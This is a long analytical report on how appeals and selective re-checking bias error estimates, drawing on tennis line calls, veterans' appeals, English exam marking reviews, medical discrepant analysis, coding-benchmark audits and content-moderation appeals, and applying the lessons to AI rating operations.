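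A mistaken "out" call in tennis resembles a mistaken "unsafe" label, because each stops something that should have gone ahead and can start an argument when someone overturns it. If raters respond as tennis officials did, the prospect of appeals will lead them to label more borderline outputs safe. Wrongly labeling an output safe may be more dangerous than wrongly labeling one unsafe.

AI rating also lacks a safeguard that tennis has. Every wrong line call hurts one of the players, so someone has a reason to challenge it, while a developer has no reason to contest a mistaken "safe" label. The tennis figures can illustrate how much this could matter. Almog and colleagues use an example in which a mistaken "in" call does ten times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. At those weights, the mistakes in 100 close balls add up to 64 units of harm without challenges (10 × 5.61 + 8.28) and 46 with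 them (10 × 4.10 + 4.92). If players had never challenged a mistaken "in" call, but officials had adjusted their calling in the same way, the total would have been 67, slightly worse than having no challenges.

The size of the effect in AI rating is hard to predict. Hawk-Eye is almost always right, and its corrections are immediate and public. A rater works in private, may never hear that a reviewer changed a label, and can reasonably believe that the reviewer was wrong. The study also can't separate the effect of machine review from that of review in general.

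### Checking drafts at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The tennis study measured how officials behave when they expect that someone may check them, while research on the Board of Veterans' Appeals measured whether the checking itself improves decisions. The Board hears American veterans' disputes with the government over disability compensation and other benefits. Veterans can appeal its decisions to a specialised federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

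For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft opinions for quality review. Full-time staff lawyers read these drafts, and when they found a legal error they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the opinion. The programme was meant to measure the Board's accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court reversed.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Drafts were selected for review at random, so reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good to begin with, and any later difference should be the effect of review. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. With so many cases the estimates are precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

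If the chance of review made judges write more carefully, the comparison could have missed that benefit, because any draft might be selected and so reviewed and unreviewed drafts would have improved together. The null result therefore applies to correcting individual drafts, and it does not contradict the finding that tennis officials changed their calls when players could challenge them.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting its accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Each error that the reviewers recorded lowered the Board's accuracy rate, so a narrow definition of error kept the rate high but left more flaws in the opinions.

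The definition was narrow. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presents findings from a later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to Board officials, reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion. Most of the review lawyers and their chief had to agree that the draft contained an error before the office could send feedback to a judge.

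About three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings or conclusions. Whether an explanation is adequate is more debatable, so a reviewer who looks only for undebatable errors would probably let many weak explanations pass. The Board's judges could also ignore the feedback, and the Board didn't monitor whether they corrected the errors before veterans received their decisions.

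Few drafts could have improved even if the judges had followed every recommendation. In the 2022 fiscal year, reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the newer appeals process. If the rate was similar in the period Ho and colleagues studied, correcting every error would have changed only about 8% of the reviewed drafts, and some of the errors would not have affected the outcome. The study is good evidence against this programme, but not against a second reading that looks for the kinds of error that matter to the court.

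### The accuracy figure and the Board's reply

In the 2022 reviews, the Board's accuracy rate was 91.9%, just under its 92% target. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it, but the two figures describe different groups of decisions. The Board says that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions. If they appeal about 8% and the court sends back 80% of those, it returns about 6% of all the Board's decisions.

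That doesn't confirm the accuracy rate either. Veterans who win have little reason to appeal, so the court rarely sees decisions that were too generous, and some veterans with good grounds for an appeal may give up. Curda reported that one official calculated the rate without anyone checking the work, and that the Board had lost the original data on the number of cases with errors for 2019 and 2020. GAO couldn't verify the published rates for those two years.

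GAO recommended that the Board write down how it calculates the rate, monitor whether judges correct errors, investigate the causes of common errors, and study how to evaluate the consistency of its judges' decisions. The Board accepted the first three, two of them only in principle, and rejected the fourth. It replied that judges must be independent and that the facts of each case differ. It also argued that the number of cases the court sends back is a poor measure of a judge's performance, because most are sent back by agreement between the parties rather than by a judge's ruling. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

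The Board is right that a returned case does not prove the original outcome was wrong. But court officials told GAO that these agreements generally involve an acknowledgement that the department made an error or needs more information. The Board's objection to studying consistency is weaker. Curda accepted that judges will differ and did not ask the Board to make them agree. A study could show whether some judges misunderstand a rule, and it would not force anyone to change a decision.

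AI rating operations could easily have the same conflict of interest. If a contractor must show its client that 95% of its ratings pass an internal audit, and the contractor's own staff decide what counts as an error, those staff would have a reason to record only the most obvious mistakes. The client could reduce the problem by having its own people check a random sample, or by rewarding auditors for finding planted errors.

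The Board's lawyers could only advise its judges, whereas a reviewer of AI ratings can normally change a wrong label. A correction programme might therefore do more good in AI rating, provided that reviewers look for the mistakes that matter. Random selection is worth copying in any case, because reviewers then also see favourable ratings that nobody would contest.

### The rule on exam marks in England

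The Board's reviewers ignored anything debatable and so may have corrected too little, whereas reviewers of school exams in England had the opposite problem. Most pupils there take GCSE exams at about 16, many take A levels at about 18, and schools can ask an exam board to review a pupil's marks. *Reflections on our review of marking consultation facts and figures* (2016), by the exam regulator Ofqual, reports that reviewers were changing "perfectly reasonable marks". It also reports that requests clustered just below grade boundaries, where one more mark could raise a grade.

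This gave an advantage to pupils whose schools were willing and able to pay for reviews. Suppose an essay could reasonably receive 6 or 7 marks, examiners are equally likely to give either, and a pupil needs 7 for the higher grade. Half of these pupils get the higher grade at first. If every pupil with a 6 requests a review and a second examiner marks the essay afresh, half of them move up to 7. No pupil with a 7 requests a review, so 75% end up with the higher grade even though the essays are no better. At a school that never requests reviews, the figure stays at 50%.

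In August 2016, Ofqual introduced a rule that a reviewer may change a mark only to correct an error. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* (2016), which explains the rule for A levels and the related AS exams, defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" given the pupil's work, the marking criteria and the exam board's procedures. The definition covers administrative slips, failures to apply the mark scheme, and unreasonable academic judgement.

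The reviewer considers each question in turn and first corrects any administrative mistake, such as an answer that nobody marked. If marking the question requires no judgement, the reviewer corrects any wrong mark. If it does require judgement, the reviewer asks whether a trained examiner could reasonably have given the original mark. If so, the mark stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one. The reviewer must record the reasons for each decision.

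Unlike a blind re-rater, who decides what mark the work deserves, a reviewer in England must start from the mark the school is challenging and decide whether it is defensible. The original mark may therefore anchor the reviewer's judgment, but a fresh mark could not settle whether the original was defensible, since two reasonable examiners may disagree.

### Mark changes before and after the rule

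Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE and GCE* (2016) compares the last summer under the old rules with the first under the new ones. GCE covers AS and A levels.

| GCSE and GCE | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested | 572,400 | 427,100 |
| Grades challenged | 480,550 | 371,600 |
| Grades changed | 90,950 | 67,900 |
| Share of challenged grades that changed | 18.9% | 18.3% |

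The numbers of changed grades and reviews both fell by a quarter, so a challenge was almost as likely to succeed as before. Reviewers may have ignored the rule, or they may have followed it while schools stopped submitting weak cases. Ofqual lists other changes that could have affected the figures, including fewer AS entries, new measures of school performance and more flexible university admissions. The process was also one-sided. Of the grades that changed in 2016, 99% went up, although some grades were protected from going down.

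Comparing subjects is more informative, because the rule should matter most where marking requires judgement, as in English, and least where most answers are right or wrong. Howard and Black (2017), in *Evaluation of Reviews of Marking and Moderation 2016*, found that small mark changes became less common in GCSE English language and English literature, while the pattern in mathematics and biology hardly changed. This is consistent with some reviewers having stopped replacing one reasonable mark with another.

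The improvement may not have lasted. Schools Week's *GCSE grade changes increase by 52% mostly due to GCSE English* (2017) reports that the number of reviews rose to 520,920 the following summer. The number of changed GCSE grades rose to 73,840, from 48,430 in 2016 according to Schools Week's *Ofqual cracks down on exam board reviewers marking changes* (2018). Ofqual's original figure for 2016 was 51,350, which would make the increase about 44%, not 52%. Most of the rise came from English, where the rule had seemed to help. Pupils were also taking new versions of the English exams that year, so the figures alone do not show that reviewers had gone back to their old habits. But Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation* (2017) concluded that efforts to apply the rule had varied between exam boards and subjects.

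### Whether reviewers followed the rule

To test this directly, Howard and Black had experts re-review 175 exam scripts in English literature, mathematics and biology that had been reviewed in 2016. Experienced reviewers worked with subject experts, who questioned them about whether the original mark was really an error. Two pairs considered the scripts separately, then met to settle the marks they disagreed on.

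| Result of the expert review | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer rightly left the mark alone | 9 | 5% |
| Original reviewer corrected an error to the same mark as the experts | 40 | 23% |
| Both changed the mark, but to different marks | 67 | 38% |
| Original reviewer changed a mark that contained no error | 35 | 20% |
| Original reviewer left an error uncorrected | 3 | 2% |
| Experts could not agree on a mark | 21 | 12% |

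Ofqual's *Distinguishing between marking errors and differences of opinion* (2017) summarises these results more favourably than its sample supports. It says reviewers followed the rules in "a clear majority of cases", made unnecessary changes in a small number and missed errors in a very small number. But Howard and Black deliberately chose few scripts with unchanged marks, so they had little chance of finding missed errors. Leaving aside the scripts on which the experts could not agree, only 12 had unchanged marks, and 3 of these contained an error. That sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, but it gives no reason to think that missed errors are rare.

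The sample is more useful for the scripts with changed marks. The original reviewers changed 142 marks that the experts could also settle, and 35 of these changes (25%) corrected no error. In another 67 cases (47%), the experts agreed that the original mark was wrong but chose a different replacement. In most of these cases, the reviewers had raised the mark by more than the experts did. In biology, the reviewers mostly raised marks, while the experts more often lowered them.

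A survey of about 1,250 marking reviewers suggests why the rule was hard to apply. Most understood the principle, but about half would give a pupil the benefit of the doubt where the first examiner had not, which the rule forbids. Only 64% said they had received training before they began reviewing, although the new rules required exam boards to provide it.

The principle could work well for AI ratings that apply a written standard, such as whether a response leaks sensitive information. A developer that contests an "unsafe" label would have to show that no competent rater could have chosen it, and could not keep asking for new opinions until one was favourable. The English evidence suggests that a team would also need to train its reviewers on difficult examples, because many people who accept the principle still want to help the person who complained.

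The rule would be less useful where raters have only a vague standard. Nearly all the scripts the experts could not agree on came from English literature, even though the examiners had a mark scheme and marked examples. Raters who score the general quality of chatbot replies disagree so widely that a reviewer could call almost any score reasonable, so the rule would protect careless ratings as well as thoughtful ones.

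## Statistical theory of re-checking only contested ratings

A developer has little reason to contest a "pass" that its model did not deserve, just as schools in England had little reason to contest a generous exam mark. Appeals can therefore correct many individual ratings and still move the total further from its true value, even if the reviewer decides every appeal correctly.

### A worked example

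Suppose raters pass or fail 1,000 outputs, of which 600 deserve to pass, and they misjudge 10% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. They wrongly fail 60 good outputs and wrongly pass 40 of the 400 bad ones, so 540 + 40 = 580 outputs pass and 420 fail. The two kinds of mistake mostly cancel out, so the number of passes is only 20 below the correct figure.

The developer then contests all 420 fails, and a perfect reviewer changes the 60 undeserved ones to passes. Wrong ratings fall from 100 to 40, but the number of passes rises from 580 to 640, which is 40 too many because nobody contested the 40 undeserved passes. Before the review, the 60 undeserved fails had more than offset them. If the reviewer also checks the 580 original passes and overturns those 40, the number of passes falls to the correct 600.

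If the reviewer also wrongly grants 5% of the appeals against the 360 deserved fails, another 18 bad outputs pass and the total reaches 658.

| What the reviewer checks | Passes | Difference from 600 | Wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 580 | −20 | 100 |
| All fails, with no mistakes | 640 | +40 | 40 |
| All fails, wrongly granting 5% of the deserved ones | 658 | +58 | 58 |
| All ratings, with no mistakes | 600 | 0 | 0 |
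| All ratings, with 5% mistakes in each direction | 590 | −10 | 50 |

The fallible reviewer leaves a similar number of wrong ratings after checking everything (50) or only the fails (58). But the number of passes is off by only 10 when everything is checked, and by 58 when only the fails are, because every remaining mistake then favours the developer. If the developer could contest the remaining 342 fails again, before a new reviewer with the same 5% error rate, it would gain about 17 more passes.

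One-sided re-checking doesn't always make the total worse. Before the appeals, the total is off by the difference between undeserved passes and undeserved fails. After a perfect reviewer has heard them, it is off by the number of undeserved passes. The appeals therefore do harm when

undeserved fails < 2 × undeserved passes,

as in the example, where 60 is less than 80. If 900 of the 1,000 outputs deserved to pass, there would be 90 undeserved fails and 10 undeserved passes, and appeals would move the total from 820 to 910, much closer to the truth.

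This matters for safety evaluations, where unsafe outputs are often rare. In the earlier example, with 2% of responses unsafe and 5% mislabelled at random, the measured unsafe rate was 6.8%. If the developer contested every "unsafe" label and the reviewer made no errors, the rate would fall to 0.02 × 0.95 = 1.9%, close to the true 2%. That figure is accurate only because the raters caught nearly all the unsafe responses. If they had missed half, the rate would be 1%, and appeals against "unsafe" labels would not reveal the missed responses.

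Appeals also make it harder to correct the pass rate for random rating error. The usual correction recovers the true pass rate from the original ratings, (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.60, but after appeals it gives (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.675. An operation should therefore keep the original ratings. It also needs them to compare models fairly, because two equally good models would score 58% and 64% if only one developer appealed.

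### Verification bias

A version of this problem occurs in medicine. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive check, such as a biopsy, after a positive first test. If researchers then evaluate the first test only on patients who had the biopsy, they misjudge its accuracy. Begg and Greenes analysed this *verification bias* in 1983.

Suppose the reviewer checks all 420 fails but only one in ten of the passes, chosen at random. Those 58 passes should include about 4 bad outputs. The reviewer then sees 364 bad outputs, of which the raters failed 360, and 114 good outputs, of which the raters passed 54. The raters therefore seem to catch 99% of bad outputs but recognise only 47% of good ones, when the true figure for each is 90%.

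The remedy is to count each checked pass ten times, because each represents ten outputs that passed. This gives 40 missed bad outputs and 540 correctly passed good ones, so the share of bad outputs caught returns to 360/400 and the share of good outputs passed returns to 540/600. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for test makers, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts adjusted estimates from designs of this kind and warns that the simple formulas give biased ones.

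The adjustment works because the reviewer picked the passes at random. A developer chooses which ratings to appeal, usually those it expects to overturn, so nobody knows how many uncontested mistakes each successful appeal represents. The success rate of appeals is also a poor guide to the raters' error rate. If the developer contests all 420 fails, 60 of which are mistakes, it wins 14% of its appeals. If it contests only the 100 it feels surest about, and these include 50 of the mistakes, it wins 50%, although the raters' error rate is 10% in both cases.

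### The dispute over discrepant analysis

A common way to save money is to re-check only the cases on which two judges disagree. Medical researchers argued about this practice in the 1990s, when laboratories began to test for chlamydia by detecting the bacterium's genetic material. The established method, growing the bacterium in culture, misses some infections, so a positive result on the new test with a negative culture might be a false alarm or an infection that the culture had missed. Many researchers tested those specimens again by another method, reclassified the patient as infected if this third test was positive, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. They called this *discrepant analysis*.

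The FDA uses an example with 220 people to show how re-checking only the contested results misleads. The example gives the definitive result for everyone, which a real study of this kind would not have.

| New test | Older test | People | Actually have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

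The two tests agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). If the researchers apply the definitive test to the other nine, it matches the new test on eight. They then replace the older test's result wherever the definitive test contradicts it, which raises agreement to 219 of 220 (99.5%). Based on the revised results, the new test appears to find 45 of 46 cases (98%), but it actually finds 44 of 51 (86%). Both tests missed the same six people with the condition, and the researchers did not re-check them because the tests agreed.

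Agreement can't fall under this procedure, because a re-test can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even replacing the definitive test with a coin flip would raise agreement. In this example, a coin would match the new test in four or five of the nine re-tests, raising agreement to about 98%.

The defence of discrepant analysis starts from a real problem, which Green, Black and Johnson pointed out in 1998. When a new test is more sensitive than the old one, many infected people will be positive on the new test and negative on the old. Researchers who treat the old test as the truth will count these correct results as false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture, the old test, finds 70 of them and gives no false positives. The new test finds 90, independently of culture, and gives 9 false positives.

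| | Truth | Compared with culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people the new test finds | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Uninfected people it clears | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

Here discrepant analysis removes nearly all the error in the second figure and adds a modest error to the first. A researcher who mainly wants to know about false alarms might reasonably accept that trade. But the example assumes that the re-test is perfect and that the new test is no more likely to miss an infection that culture also missed. If both tests tend to miss infections in patients with few bacteria, the first figure becomes more inflated.

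Hadgu, who had opened the argument in The Lancet with *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), rejected the defence. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1999) uses an example from the published literature to argue that the method can overstate both figures by enough to matter clinically. It also objects in principle that a new test should have no part in deciding who is really ill, but in discrepant analysis the new test's result helps determine whose status the researchers reconsider.

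Hadgu's objection is sound in principle, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is in a given study. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, re-testing only the discrepant samples raised the share of uninfected women whom a new test cleared from 88.6% to 93.6%, and the share of infected women it found from 93.6% to 94.5%. Some of that rise may be a fair correction, but the design can't separate it from the rise that re-testing only disagreements was bound to produce. *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia* (Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues, 2001) instead compared the tests with one another, because relative measures are less prone to this bias. The FDA accepts that a definitive re-test of the disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, though not by how much.

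The re-test must also be independent of the tests it checks. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens*, a review of tests for stomach infections, notes that researchers had settled disagreements about a new genetic test with other genetic tests, which would be expected to favour it. When the new test was positive and the standard method negative, the re-tests generally supported the new test. When the new test was negative and the standard method positive, they more often supported the standard method, so a re-test that shares the new test's technique doesn't always agree with it.

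Some laboratories still report improved figures after re-testing discrepant results, as in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*. Others have become more careful. For *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers re-tested 86 discrepant results with a third test, which matched the new test in 64% of them. They reported this but did not reclassify any results, because a test applied only to disagreements could not establish which result was correct.

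AI rating operations use much the same design when they send only disagreements to an adjudicator. The garlic oil advice would never have reached one, because all five raters approved it. Any agreement figure that a team calculates after adjudication will also be higher, even if the adjudicator's judgments are poor. FDA's advice to publish the original table of results and re-check some of the cases on which everyone agreed applies well here too.

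### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

The same question of selection arises in a well-known audit of an AI benchmark, although the audit examined automated tests rather than human ratings. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it solves the problem if the changed code passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

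OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of these problems, 27.6% of the set. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any faults they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

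The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, so the total number of faulty problems could be anywhere from 82 to 444. For tests that reject correct solutions, the true number is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, because models would tend to fail those problems, which would bring them into the audit.

But a model easily passes a problem whose tests accept incorrect solutions, so such a problem would tend to stay among the 362. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems and none of the 82 faulty ones. An audit of failures alone would remove the faulty problems and raise the model's score from 80% to 400/418, or 96%. If a fuller audit then found that lax tests had accepted 40 incomplete solutions, the score would drop to 360/418, or 86%.

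Passing a problem's tests doesn't prove that they were fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found evidence that the model's training had included information about the answers. On one problem, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the feature the tests required.

OpenAI wanted to know whether models were still failing because of their own limitations or because of the benchmark, so it was right to look at failures. It stopped reporting the benchmark rather than recalculating anyone's score. But without a comparison group of problems that models usually solve, the audit can't show how much more common faults were among the difficult ones.

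Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem for these kinds of fault. If the later audit is right, at least 82 faulty problems passed that review. The engineers in the later audit knew which problems a strong model kept failing, which may have helped them find real faults or made them readier to blame the tests.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter screened the benchmark's 731 public tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken, and only these received a thorough review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), while a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each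 task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

This audit did look for lax tests. They were the fault the engineers named most often for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. But 445 tasks got no thorough review, so the estimate depends on how many broken tasks the filter missed. Mixing in a few dozen unflagged tasks without the engineers' knowledge would have given some idea of that number.

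### What granted appeals can prove

Contested decisions can set a minimum for the error rate, but they can't provide an estimate of it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three authors at Meta, works this out for automated systems that remove content from online platforms. Users can appeal, and the platform restores the content if it agrees that the removal was wrong. The argument is theoretical and the paper reports no data, although a company like Meta presumably has the necessary records.

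Let D be the number of automated removals in a defined group, R the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and F the unknown number of wrongful removals. The basic result is

R ≤ F.

If every reversal identifies a different wrongful removal from the group, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrongful ones, so R can't exceed F. This is true no matter who appealed or why, though R will be far below F if most people with a good case never complain. Agarwal and colleagues avoid generalising from a selected group, citing Begg and Greenes on the danger of doing so.

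The proof requires four conditions. Each reversal must belong to a removal in the group, so this month's reversals can't be counted against this month's removals if some of the reversals concern older decisions. The platform must count each removal only once. The second reviewer must use the same evidence, policy and standard of proof as the first, so restorations based on new evidence or made out of generosity don't count. Finally, each reversal must correctly identify a mistake under the platform's own policy. "Wrongful" here means contrary to that policy, whether or not the policy is a good one.

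Because reviewers sometimes restore content that the system rightly removed, Agarwal and colleagues let ε be the share of reversals that are not real corrections. Then

F ≥ (1 − ε)R.

Suppose a platform has set an error budget b, the largest share of removals that may be wrong. If (1 − ε)R / D is greater than b, the platform has exceeded its budget, provided it set that budget in advance for this particular group of decisions. One bad month would not violate a budget that was only a long-run average or an aspiration.

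In the paper's example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 and has an error budget of 3%. The reversals amount to 4.7% of removals. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the conclusion fails only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals were mistaken, which is

ε = 1 − 30,000 / 47,000 ≈ 36.2%.

The platform also needn't wait for every appeal. It would pass 30,000 reversals once about 64% of the appeals had arrived, and later appeals could only add to that total.

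Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this break-even value is usually high enough for a platform to act without measuring ε. That is too optimistic, because even a fairly good reviewer can be wrong on a third of granted appeals if most of the contested removals were right. Suppose users contest 200,000 removals, of which 30,000 were wrongful, and the reviewer correctly reverses all of those. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 10% of the other 170,000, that adds 17,000 reversals, for a total of exactly 47,000. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the reviewer wrongly overturned only 5% of the deserved fails, yet 18 of the 78 successful appeals (23%) were mistakes. The paper describes how to measure ε by having someone judge a sample of granted appeals again without knowing the outcome, and platforms would be wise to do this before relying on a result.

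Even when the figure stays below the budget, total mistakes may exceed it, because the uncontested removals could contain any number of them. A platform can also keep the figure low by granting fewer appeals. If the second reviewer misreads the policy in the same way the automated system does, the reviewer will uphold the wrongful removals and the check will miss them.

Agarwal and colleagues first built a check that compares the platform's reversals with an audit of a random sample, but found that it does not test moderation quality. The platform uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on wrongful removals that should hold in, for example, 97.5% of audits, and raises an alarm if reversals exceed it. Reversals can't exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they can exceed the limit only when the limit is too low, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If moderation gets worse,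 a sound audit finds more mistakes and the limit rises too. An alarm is therefore more likely to result from faulty records or a faulty audit than from poor moderation.

A similar result holds for harmful content that the system left up. If users report it and the platform agrees that it broke the rules all along, each confirmed report is a known miss. With 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, the system caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the violating content, even if every removal was right. It could not have met a target of 95%. This ceiling will be too low unless the removals include all violating content in the category that the platform took down by any route.

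The reasoning should carry over to AI rating, though nobody appears to have tried it there. Suppose a contractor promises that no more than 10% of its "fail" ratings will be wrong. In the worked example, 60 of 420 fails were correctly reversed, or 14.3%, so the contractor has broken its promise. If the developer had contested only half the fails and won 30 appeals, the figure would be 7.1%, and the client could not tell whether the promise had been kept. The bound also does not cover undeserved passes, so people need a way to report those. The condition about evidence may be the hardest to meet, because a developer who appeals will often supply context that the rater never had.

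### What European law leaves out

The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes platforms publish some of the figures this check needs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Article 15(1)(e) requires indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and that Article 42(2)(c) requires the accuracy indicators for each official language. Rules from 2024 also require platforms to report precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violating content they removed), and to explain how they calculated them.

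The law requires platforms to report their accuracy but doesn't define it, so a platform could report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. Appeals could never contradict this figure because it is calculated from them, and the platform could raise it by rejecting more appeals. The law also doesn't require platforms to set an accuracy target in advance, so there is no error budget to compare with the reversals.

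The authors propose that platforms publish a target for each defined group of decisions, set independently of appeal results, along with the number of reversals and confirmed misses. They admit that platforms might respond by setting very lax targets, and suggest requiring them to publish the targets they use internally. Outsiders would have trouble verifying that the published targets are the ones used internally.

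According to European Commission figures that the paper cites, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them. That 30% is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, for the same reason that the share of cases sent back to the veterans' board was not the board's error rate. The totals also don't show whether any single platform missed a target. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the platform decisions in the cases they closed, but these were mostly disputes that people had thought worth taking further.

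### Override rates

Organisations that use AI advice often also know what share of recommendations their experts override. This share may differ from the AI system's error rate. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording an override whenever an expert explicitly contests a recommendation, alongside separate scores for how well the recommendation follows policy and evidence. This concept paper leaves it to later research to test whether the scores predict what happens to the people concerned.

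An invented case from the paper shows why an override can be hard to interpret. An AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. This follows the lender's policy, but the evidence that short employment predicts default is weak. The loan officer overrides the recommendation and tells the system how the applicant has recovered since a bankruptcy, and the system then recommends conditional approval. The first recommendation was poorly justified, but the officer also had information the system lacked. Under the conditions Agarwal and colleagues set, a reversal based on new information would not count as a correction.

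Experts also override good recommendations and accept bad ones. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that experts override, and f the share of right ones that they override, then

override rate = wh + (1 − w)f.

Consider two systems that each make 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Override rate |
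|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 30 | 18 | 4.8% |
| System B | 40 | 30 | 18 | 4.8% |

System A makes two and a half times as many mistakes as System B, but their override rates are identical. That rate is higher than System B's 4% error rate, so an override rate is not a lower bound on the error rate unless someone first removes the mistaken overrides.

Changes in the override rate over time are also hard to interpret. If the experts using System A came to trust it more and caught only 10 of its 100 mistakes, the override rate would fall from 4.8% to 2.8%, and a manager might conclude that the system had improved. This is a realistic risk, since Jain and colleagues found that people who saw an AI fact-checker's verdict relied on it too heavily. To tell whether trust or accuracy had increased, the organisation would need independent judgements of some recommendations that its experts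 had accepted.

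## Reports from inside AI rating operations

AI companies rarely publish the independent judgements needed to interpret their override rates. Outsiders know about their rating operations mainly from leaked guidelines, interviews, a union survey, researchers' fieldwork and companies' own accounts of what went wrong. These sources can show that a procedure exists and suggest how it might bias ratings, but not how often it does, because workers with a grievance are more likely to talk to reporters and companies choose what to disclose.

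### The search for raters who use AI

Contractors who rate ChatGPT's responses must explain their ratings in writing. According to Punto Informatico, they have to note at least three points on which the responses match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants. Written reasons give a reviewer something to check, but they take time, and a rater in a hurry may have an AI system write them.

For the article on dismissals, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, a project can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had been dismissed for using AI. One said this happens "all the time", but the article gives no count.

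The ban helps keep ratings independent of the models. Reviewers can't even use AI translation or Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. The guidelines describe AI detectors as unreliable, so reviewers have to rely on their own reading. They look for very fast work, repetitive words and AI-style punctuation, such as frequent em dashes. Under the guidelines, they must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue.

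It is unclear how often these judgements are right. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether the text came from AI, and one of them told Cox that the answer is usually yes. They may be good at spotting AI text, or they may tend to agree with a colleague who is already clearly suspicious. An operation could test this by mixing in explanations that it knows people wrote without AI and counting how many the reviewers flag.

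Some suspicions are correct. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Mercor did not specify in its statement what counts as confirmation or whether raters can respond before being removed. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

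### Withheld reasons

Reviewers may not tell raters why they suspect them, although an honest rater who knew the reason could often answer it. A rater accused of working too fast could point out that they had done hundreds of similar tasks, and one accused of writing like a machine could produce something they wrote ten years ago. A rater told only that their work lacks authenticity can only deny it. Someone who did use AI would deny it too, so the appeal can't help the reviewer tell them apart.

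Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use AI. Reviewers who keep their clues secret catch 40 of them and wrongly suspect 2% of the 950 honest raters, which is 19 people. If the operation instead tells suspected raters its reasons, more of the AI users learn to hide and reviewers catch only 30, but 15 of the 19 honest raters successfully defend themselves.

| | Reasons withheld | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
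| AI users removed | 40 | 30 |
| AI users who remain | 10 | 20 |
| Honest raters removed | 19 | 4 |
| Honest share of those removed | 32% | 12% |

In this example, secrecy removes ten more AI users, but fifteen more honest raters lose their work. If the false-suspicion rate were 0.2% instead of 2%, only about two honest raters would be at risk, and secrecy would look much better. An operation that doesn't know its false-suspicion rate can't sensibly choose between the two policies.

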